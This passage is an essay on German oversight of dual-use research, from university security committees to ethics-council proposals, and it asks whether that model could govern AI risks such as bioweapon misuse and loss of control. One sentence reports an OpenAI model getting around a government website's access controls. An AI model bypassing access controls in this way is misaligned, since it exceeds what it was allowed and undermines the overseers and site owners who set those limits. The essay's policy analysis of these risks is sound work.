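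To help decide whether they need advice, researchers answer four questions, including whether they can rule out that the work is security-relevant and whether partners or funders create a risk. In its examination, the committee considers seven more, including how likely direct misuse is, how much damage it could do, whether countermeasures exist, whether similar results are already public and what harm could follow if nobody did the research. The last five concern the verdict, such as whether conditions could reduce the risk enough and whether the committee should look at the project again later.

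The guidance improves on the Council's text in some respects. The Council did not specify what it meant by "directly". Under the guidance, misuse is direct if it requires no substantial further steps, and committees should consider the skills, equipment, resources and time that a misuser would need. The guidance also covers misuse by the researchers themselves, whereas the Council's definition mentioned only others.

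One of the questions on the verdict is whether the work could produce something that others could "with high probability" directly misuse to do serious harm. This is the wrong threshold for a catastrophic risk. An experiment with a 1% chance of leading to a deliberate pandemic would be among the most dangerous in the country, yet a committee could truthfully answer no. The other questions do cover the size of the damage, so a careful committee would notice the problem, but a committee in a hurry might not.

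Suppose the virologist from the earlier example, who wants to make an animal virus more transmissible, works at a university with such a statute. She should apply to the KEF before she starts. If she doesn't, the committee can open a case itself after a tip, and she must answer truthfully and hand over documents. The chair makes a first assessment within about two weeks, and a full examination should take no more than four weeks after that. The committee has at least five members, at least half of them scientists. It should include a lawyer and someone from ethics, philosophy or theology, but the statute does not require a security expert.

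If the committee finds the experiment indefensible, it advises the researcher not to carry it out, gives its reasons and informs the university's management. The statute describes the committee's decision as an aid that does not bind her, and the responsibility remains hers.

The Joint Committee also considers it inappropriate to prescribe general ethical criteria or "red lines", and wants every project assessed individually under local conditions. This makes sense for a system that covers everything from linguistics to virology, because hardly any line would suit both, but less so for the few experiments that could start a pandemic. One university could reject such an experiment while another approved it, although the people at risk would be the same.

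### Salloch's objection and the best reply

The medical ethicist Sabine Salloch explained in 2018 why she thought scientists could not do this job alone. She wrote mainly about medical research ethics committees, which review studies on human subjects. Some institutions had also asked these committees to assess DURC. Her criticism is still relevant because about a third of today's KEFs and similar bodies are committees of this type.

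Salloch started from the sociology of the professions. Society allows doctors and other professionals to regulate themselves because they have special knowledge and commit to ethical rules. She argued that this arrangement does not work for dual-use research of concern (DURC). Professional rules bind only members of the profession, but the danger comes mostly from outsiders. Professionals can claim authority only in their own field, and scientists are seldom experts on terrorism. Security agencies would also hesitate to share secret information with a university committee. Scientists also have a conflict of interest, because their careers depend on new results and publications.

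She wanted scientists to continue training, raising awareness and advising colleagues who see a problem in their own work, but she also wanted legal oversight of high-risk research. This is close to what the Council had proposed.

Her point about outsiders is the weakest of these, because professional ethics often covers what members hand to other people. A pharmacist's duties, for example, include protecting the public by refusing a customer's suspicious request for a dangerous drug.

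The best reply to her other points is that a law would still depend on scientists, because researchers who never thought about misuse would not have consulted the Council's commission either. Local committees can get researchers across a whole university to think about misuse, which a national commission with ten cases a year could not. The committees' votes are advisory, but they are gaining some force because journals and funders increasingly ask for them, according to DFG and Leopoldina. Their advisory status matters less if a researcher can neither publish nor get a grant without a favourable vote.

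This argument strongly supports having KEFs, but it is a weak case against adding a commission because it does not show that a committee of university colleagues can judge what a terrorist group is capable of. Even according to the guidance, assessing risks from foreign states or military partners often takes knowledge of security policy or of particular countries that not every KEF has. So Salloch's last two objections still apply to the small number of projects where a mistake could be catastrophic.

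### A national body returns, for a different danger

By 2025, German politicians and science organisations were again discussing a national body. Russia's war against Ukraine and competition with China had made them worry about espionage and about partners in authoritarian states, a subject usually called research security.

In May 2025, the Wissenschaftsrat (German Science Council), which advises the federal and state governments, adopted the position paper *Wissenschaft und Sicherheit in Zeiten weltpolitischer Umbrüche*, to which the foreign intelligence service had contributed. The paper recommends a National Platform for Knowledge Security, where scientists and politicians would work together. Researchers and institutions would still assess their own risks first. The platform would quickly give them the information they lack, and its role would be only advisory.

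The Bundestag's research committee discussed research security on 5 November 2025. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme des Sachverständigen Prof. Dr. Christian Hummert*, Hummert (2025), one of the invited experts, proposed a firmer arrangement, a national body of scientists and officials attached to a ministry. He argued that it should not belong to a science organisation because intelligence services hold much of the knowledge needed to assess security risks and cannot share all of it with universities. Salloch had made nearly the same point seven years earlier.

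His proposals have a lot in common with the Council's:

| | German Ethics Council, 2014 | DFG and Leopoldina, 2014 | Hummert, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Misuse of dangerous biology | Misuse of research in any field | Espionage and loss of knowledge |
| Definition | Binding, with a list of agents | General description | Binding, with a list of technologies |
| National body | Commission that votes on projects | Joint Committee that supports KEFs | Body under a ministry that keeps the lists |
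| Grants | None after a negative vote | Applicants mention the risks | Only with proof of adequate security |
| Local level | DURC officer | KEF | Committees modelled on KEFs |

He also wanted to change how universities reward scientists, so that withholding a dangerous result would no longer damage a career. This would have made the last step of the Council's code easier to follow.

The similarity shows that the Council's instruments were practical enough for others to propose again, but politicians were now worried about a different danger. A body designed to detect foreign espionage will not necessarily notice a risky experiment by a German virologist working with German colleagues, and almost nothing in the new proposals would require anyone to vote on such an experiment. But a body with security expertise and a legal definition could take on DURC later with few extra resources. A recent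 Deutscher Bundestag paper on AI models in the life sciences, which includes a chapter on biosecurity and biological weapons, may give it a reason to do so.

### Rules in Brussels and Washington

The EU may require some biosecurity measures that Germany left voluntary. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a European Biotech Act, which would require suppliers of sensitive products such as synthetic DNA to check orders and customers, as some DNA companies already do. The checks would cover universities and also commercial buyers, which the KEF system mostly does not reach. The act would control access to materials but would not provide for a commission to decide whether an experiment is worth the risk.

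Binding rules can be unreliable too, as the USA shows. On 5 May 2025, a day before the 2024 US policy on dual-use research was due to take effect, President Trump issued an executive order superseding it. He told officials to suspend federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and to replace the policy within 120 days, a deadline they missed. An American president can stop a whole class of publicly funded experiments almost overnight because they are dangerous, which no German body can do, but American researchers have spent more than a year without knowing the permanent rules. The German committees are weak, but a virologist in Germany can find out now whom to consult and what the committee will ask.

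### How advice gets displaced

The Bundestag could decline the law and still appear to take the problem seriously, because the scientists had offered a respectable alternative that required almost nothing of the government. No minister had to say that the German Ethics Council was wrong. Replacing a proposal this way is harder to resist than rejecting it openly, because there is no refusal to argue against. The Council held the joint symposium in November 2014, and one of its members spoke at the Joint Committee's information day in April 2016, two months before the vote. Both were sensible, but they helped the rival plan a little by making it look like a continuation of the Council's work.

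The first sign came in 2013, when the organisations that the Council might want to regulate formed their own working group. A council in that position can ask them, while it is still drafting, which measures they would oppose and what they would accept instead. The German Council might then have learned a year earlier that the virologists preferred an existing committee, when it could still have built that into the plan.

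Another sign that a narrow proposal is in trouble is that replies to it broaden the subject. When a reply to a proposal about pandemic viruses starts to discuss 3D printing and linguistics, the problem appears to exist everywhere and so seems to call for general principles. The Council could have answered that its proposed law was meant for about ten projects a year and that general principles were welcome for everything else. Catenhusen said roughly this in 2015, but by then he was one of six experts.

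Later, people begin to report activity as success. Letters sent, contacts named and committees founded are easy to count, and in 2016 they were the only information members of parliament had. A council should also worry if it is promised a review "in one or two years" without a date, a responsible person or a standard.

The German Ethics Council had planned for review through a report to the Bundestag every four years. But the proposed law contained both this reporting duty and the commission, so when parliament declined to pass it, neither was enacted. A council would do better to request the review separately, with a date and a test that applies to whatever the government chooses.

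## How ethics councils have dealt with AI, and how far the comparison holds

In 2023, nine years after its biosecurity opinion, the German Ethics Council published *Humans and Machines*, a long opinion on AI that has little in common with the earlier one. The president of the Bundestag had asked in October 2020 for a treatise on the ethics of relations between people and machines. This request was much more open than the 2012 request that led to the biosecurity opinion, in which two ministers asked whether particular rules were sufficient.

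### The 2023 opinion on humans and machines

When the German Ethics Council (2023) released its opinion on AI, its chair, Alena Buyx, said, "AI must not be used to replace people." The Council asked whether people gain or lose freedom to act and responsibility when they hand tasks over to machines in medicine, schools, public communication and public administration. If a welfare office uses software to assess applicants, for example, the Council wants a person to have the power and the duty to make the final decision.

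The opinion ends with ten topics that matter in all four fields, including privacy, discrimination and the loss of human skills. None is about mass deaths, though two come close. The Council warned that one-sided dependence on digital infrastructure could leave a society open to attack in a crisis. It also observed that use is hard to tell from misuse with a technology as versatile as machine learning, and it wanted developers to plan for dual use from the start.

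The recommendation on misuse neither defines the dangerous cases nor proposes a commission to judge them. The Council did ask for well-equipped supervisory institutions, but their purpose was to prevent discrimination. It also suggested using open source methods to check that developers meet high security and privacy standards. Openness helps outsiders find faults, but if a model could help someone build a weapon, openness would also make misuse harder to prevent. In 2014 the Council had wanted researchers to consider withholding results for that reason.

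The Council also chose to concentrate on philosophical concepts rather than law. It explained that international companies drive much of AI development, which makes rules above the national level more important, such as the AI Act that the EU was then still negotiating. In 2014, by contrast, it had designed a German statute in some detail.

One of these concepts, action, matters for loss of control. The Council holds that software does not act or decide in the strict sense, because it has no intentions. At the launch, the Deutscher Ethikrat (2023) gave the short answer "no" to whether machines, including future ones, could act with full intention. It reserves the term "strong AI" for systems with mental states, insight and emotions, so even a perfect imitation of human thought would not qualify.

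AI systems could get out of control even if they want nothing. A virus has no intentions either, and the same Council had treated an altered virus as a threat to very many people. When OpenAI's model got around the access controls of a government website, the data left the site whether or not the model had a mind. Classifying systems by whether they have mental states may help settle who is responsible for the harm they do, but it doesn't show how much harm they could do.

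The Council wrote that the use of AI must not come at the expense of effective ways to control it. A working group could have started from that sentence and asked what happens when people lose control of a system far more capable than a welfare office's software.

### What the Council took up afterwards

According to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Jahresbericht 2025* (2026), a newly composed Council chose long-term care and neurotechnology as its next subjects in January 2025 and kept the role of the state for later. Members had debated these three and two other shortlisted proposals, pregnancy and the end of life, in public. None of the five was about dangers from AI, although the Council mentions progress in AI as one reason why devices that read or influence the brain may soon spread beyond medicine.

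In October 2025 the president of the Bundestag, Julia Klöckner, asked the Council to look at social media and young people. AI was a side issue. The Council noted in its annual report that banning under-16s from social media would not deal with the risks of other digital products, such as online games and generative AI. On 11 June 2026 it published *Schutz, Teilhabe und Befähigung von Kindern und Jugendlichen in der digitalen Welt*. The subject given in the title, the protection, participation and empowerment of children and young people in the digital world, is far from catastrophic risk.

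These choices are weak evidence that the Council thinks catastrophic AI risk unimportant, because it can write only a few opinions in a term and the shortlist dates from early 2025. They do show that the Council may not take up the subject unless someone raises it. The Council may soon be better prepared for it, since on 30 November 2026 it announced the appointment of Catrin Misselhorn, a philosopher known for her work on machine ethics.

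### The scientists' committee on generative AI

The Joint Committee of the DFG and the Leopoldina, whose plan displaced the Council's, has written more directly about the misuse of AI. In an April 2022 talk on the committee's work, *Gemeinsamer Ausschuss zum Umgang mit sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung in Deutschland*, the computer scientist Lengauer (2022) gave tools for criminal hackers and mass surveillance as the examples for AI. By November 2024, when Lengauer was co-chair, the examples had changed to weapons.

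Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert describe how researchers took a program that drug developers use to predict whether a substance is poisonous and made it search for poisons instead. Within a few hours, it had identified thousands of highly toxic molecules, most of them hardly known, that might be usable as weapons. Someone would still have to make most of them and test their stability and effects on the body. In another study, US military researchers trained ChatGPT to draw up plans for simulated battles, which it did better than programs written for that purpose.

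The committee concluded that the benefits of AI for research on proteins and pathogens still clearly exceeded the risks of misuse. It may well have been right in 2024, but it did not explain how it compared them. Its distinction between known and new agents is more useful. Many experts pointed out that enough dangerous substances and pathogens are already well described without AI. For these, AI mainly makes the knowledge easier to get. A new agent is a different problem, because existing tests might not detect it and nobody would have a remedy ready.

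The English edition published by the DFG mentions two possible safeguards: a voluntary pledge by researchers in the USA to use these technologies only for peaceful purposes, and AI-based checks on DNA orders. The section on generative AI does not propose a new review body, which is consistent with the committee's confidence in self-regulation.

Some members did test the existing system, though, by taking the study of toxic molecules through a simulated consultation with a local KEF, using the Joint Committee's standard questions. So a procedure that grew out of a dispute over a bird flu virus can at least be applied to software. The committee also showed the film *Oppenheimer* in January 2024 and held a discussion on which technology could become the next atomic bomb. According to the Leopoldina, the committee's mandate now runs until 2030, which gives it time to develop the subject.

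### Parliament's own study

The closest German counterpart to the 2014 opinion is the Deutscher Bundestag's *Biotechnologie und künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The study comes from the Bundestag's Office of Technology Assessment (TAB), which advises parliament on the consequences of new technology. At the Defence Committee's initiative, parliament's research committee commissioned the office to study how AI and biotechnology together might help someone make biological weapons.

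The office worked much as the Council had. It commissioned two outside studies, one on existing rules and one on the knowledge and equipment needed to make and use a biological weapon, and it considered scenarios with very large numbers of deaths. In its worst case, an attacker makes a virus that can cause a pandemic, infects himself and passes it on. Such an attack avoids the need for mass production and a missile, which has kept the largest biological weapons out of reach of everyone except states.

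The office thought it still fairly unlikely that people with little or no training could carry out such a project, but said that nobody can reliably predict how soon this might change. It advised considering further precautions now because the event would be extreme, even if it is very improbable. This reasoning applies the weak precautionary principle to AI.

One of its options is a national advisory body of experts from several disciplines. The body would help decide whether to restrict access to the most capable biological AI models or to the data needed to train them. It could also be part of an "if-then" strategy proposed by the US National Academies, in which experts regularly reassess the risks and results above an agreed threshold lead to stricter measures. This body would mainly advise on policy, whereas the DURC Commission proposed by the Council would have voted on individual projects.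 In a footnote, the office reminded members of parliament that the legislature had not implemented the Council's recommendations.

| | Who asked | Harms covered | Deaths on a mass scale | Review body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity opinion, 2014 | Two federal ministers | Misuse of dangerous biology | Yes | Commission that votes on projects |
| AI opinion, 2023 | President of the Bundestag | Loss of responsibility, skills and privacy; discrimination | Not among the ten general topics | Institutions to prevent discrimination |
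| Joint Committee on generative AI, 2024 | DFG and Leopoldina | Weapons and military planning | Only by implication | None proposed |
| Technology assessment office, 2026 | Research committee, at the Defence Committee's initiative | Biological weapons made with the help of AI | Yes | Expert advisory body, as an option |

The office is not an ethics council, and it lists options without choosing between them. It wrote that any limits on access would have to be weighed very carefully against the harm they could do to medical research, including research on remedies for an attack, but it left this weighing to others. In 2014, weighing freedom of research against safety was the Council's main task. The office's study also covers AI only as a tool for making biological weapons, so it does not address loss of control.

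The German experience does not show whether councils elsewhere, such as the European Group on Ethics (which advises the European Commission) or France's national committee on digital ethics, have gone further. The idea that the 2014 opinion could serve as a model for AI in general is an inference from the German documents.

### What the two cases have in common

In 2014, the German Ethics Council, a general ethics body, agreed on legal measures against a mass-casualty risk even though it did not know how likely the risk was and its members disagreed about bans. It used the same methods as for any other subject and borrowed most of its definition from an American board.

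A council that took up AI could draw on even more existing work. The EU's code of practice names four risks that developers must assess, and some companies publish the capabilities at which they promise stronger safeguards. Council members would not need to know how to train a model, just as the theologians of 2014 did not need to know how to grow a virus.

The main objection is that the Council could rely on settled science. Virologists understood how influenza spreads, so nobody had to debate whether a contagious and deadly strain would be a disaster. AI experts disagree about whether a loss of control is likely, what it would look like and whether it could kill many people.

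This objection is much stronger for loss of control than for misuse. If somebody uses a model to help make a pandemic virus, the result is the same pandemic that the Council considered in 2014, made with a new tool. For loss of control, a council would have to spend far more time establishing what the danger is, but it could still recommend a review even before its members agreed on what the danger is. In 2014, the Council recommended compulsory consultation even though some people considered the misuse of research too abstract a danger to justify restrictions on science.

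### Few projects, but much larger ones

The Council could recommend a single commission because that commission would have little to review. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert report from the Joint Committee's surveys that research of serious concern is still rare at universities and institutes. But AI is already part of ordinary work in all four fields the Council examined in 2023, and no commission could review every use.

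A commission could review each of the most capable models before its release without reading users' conversations. Only a few companies train such models, so the number of cases might be manageable, but each would be much larger than an experiment with a virus. In an application, a virologist states what she wants to find out, which virus she will use and how she will change it. There is no such plan for a general-purpose model. People use it for thousands of purposes, and some of its abilities may surprise its developers. Part-time members could read the virologist's application and vote after an afternoon's discussion, but they would need a permanent staff to test the model.

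Wide use also makes caution more disruptive. Under the Council's plan, a negative vote would have deprived one research group of a grant, whereas withdrawing a popular model could disrupt the hospitals, schools and offices that rely on it. The Council described this problem in 2023 when it wrote about "path dependencies", early decisions that become difficult to reverse. This is a good reason to review a model before release, when nobody depends on it yet. The American biosecurity board drew the same lesson from the ferret experiments.

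### Companies in other countries

The Council's strongest tool was public funding, and most of the leading AI companies neither need German grants nor work in Germany. This is the most serious difference between the two cases, but it is easy to exaggerate. No German commission could have stopped the ferret experiments either, but the Council still proposed rules for German laboratories.

In 2014 Germany had its own research community to regulate. It has far fewer developers of the most capable AI models, so a purely national law would achieve less. A country can still bind private companies on its own territory. The Deutscher Bundestag study gives the example of Denmark, which in 2008 began to treat research directly usable for biological weapons as a controlled technology, whether a university, a company or the armed forces does it. Israel passed such a law the same year, but its state comptroller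 later complained that it was largely not applied.

AI companies are in one respect easier to influence from abroad than virologists. An AI company wants German customers, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka needed nothing from Germany. The EU can therefore attach conditions to selling a model in Europe, and a company that cares about that market will probably meet them wherever it does its research. These conditions protect less against dangers that arise before a model is on sale, such as a loss of control during training in California.

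### Opinions that take years

The biosecurity opinion took 21 months from request to publication, and the one on AI took 29. ChatGPT, which the Council mentions as an example, came out less than four months before the AI opinion. The Council finished its work on children in the digital world in about eight months, but that is still a long time in AI.

Parliament's office had the same difficulty. The previous Bundestag's research committee commissioned the office's study before the term ended in March 2025, and the finished text includes evidence up to May 2026. It therefore does not cover Anthropic's less confident June assessment, which came out before the committee's chair signed the preface on 8 July.

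An ethics council can avoid much of this problem by leaving the estimates to someone else. How much the latest model helps a novice may change within weeks, but other questions stay the same for years, such as who should decide about a release, how much evidence of safety is enough and what should happen if the tests are inconclusive. The 2014 dispute over whether to weigh each case or presume the most dangerous work inadmissible did not depend on the latest experiment. A council could answer such questions and recommend that a technical body keep the estimates up to date, which is how the if-then strategy would work.

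Access to evidence is harder to arrange. The Deutscher Bundestag study warns that hardly any of the trials of AI assistance had been peer reviewed, and that their sponsors often withhold the tasks and raw data for security reasons. In 2014, most of the biology the Council needed was in journals, whereas much of what outsiders want to know about AI models is known only to the companies that sell them. The Council can invite a company to a hearing but has no power to demand documents.

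### Where German advice could still matter

The European Commission does have that power, so the most useful advice may be about what Germany should argue for in Brussels. Germany doesn't always favour caution there. Its government backed a higher computation threshold in the AI Act, and an ethics council could have examined beforehand how that would affect safety.

Parliament's study points to a gap that needs attention, because it is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that specialise in biology, such as those that design proteins. An analysis from early 2025 by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research institute, considered it likely that the most advanced of them count as general-purpose models, and a realistic possibility that some would count as models with systemic risk. But the Act exempts models that serve only research and development, and this exemption may apply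 to many biological models.

The proposed European Biotech Act could fill part of this gap. The Commission would monitor the "biological systemic risk" of AI models and suggest countermeasures with advice from an international group of biosecurity experts. A German council could say who should belong to this group and what it should be able to find out.

Public procurement is another possibility. A ministry that buys an AI system can ask for evidence that it is safe, just as a research funder can set conditions for a grant. The Council already wants especially high standards in public administration, because citizens often can't avoid the systems that authorities use. But EU procurement law requires conditions to relate to what the authority is buying, so a ministry could demand tests of the model it wants to use but would find it harder to set terms for the company's next, more dangerous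 one. German authorities are also a small part of a global market, so a company might decline the contract. Procurement would have more effect if several European governments asked for the same tests.

The 2014 plan fits best in research funded by the German state. The office suggests that the government could require all research funders to limit synthetic DNA purchases to suppliers that check their orders and customers. Similar conditions could apply to contract laboratories and to "cloud labs", automated laboratories that scientists operate over the internet.

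Funders could also act before a dangerous biological model exists. To predict whether a change to a virus would make it more contagious, a model would need large, high-quality datasets that link viral genes to properties such as transmissibility. Such data are still largely missing, according to the Deutscher Bundestag study. Where German public money pays to produce them, the situation is almost the one the Council had in mind, with a small number of life sciences projects inside the country and a funder who can refuse. The Council's definition of dual use research of concern already covers knowledge and technologies as well as viruses, so a dataset could fall under it.

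A commission would still have to weigh the danger against the data's value for vaccines, and scientists elsewhere might publish similar data anyway. Some experts therefore propose graded access, under which most biological data remain open but researchers must identify themselves and obtain approval to use the most sensitive collections. This would disadvantage smaller institutions and researchers in poorer countries unless somebody made sure they could get approval too.
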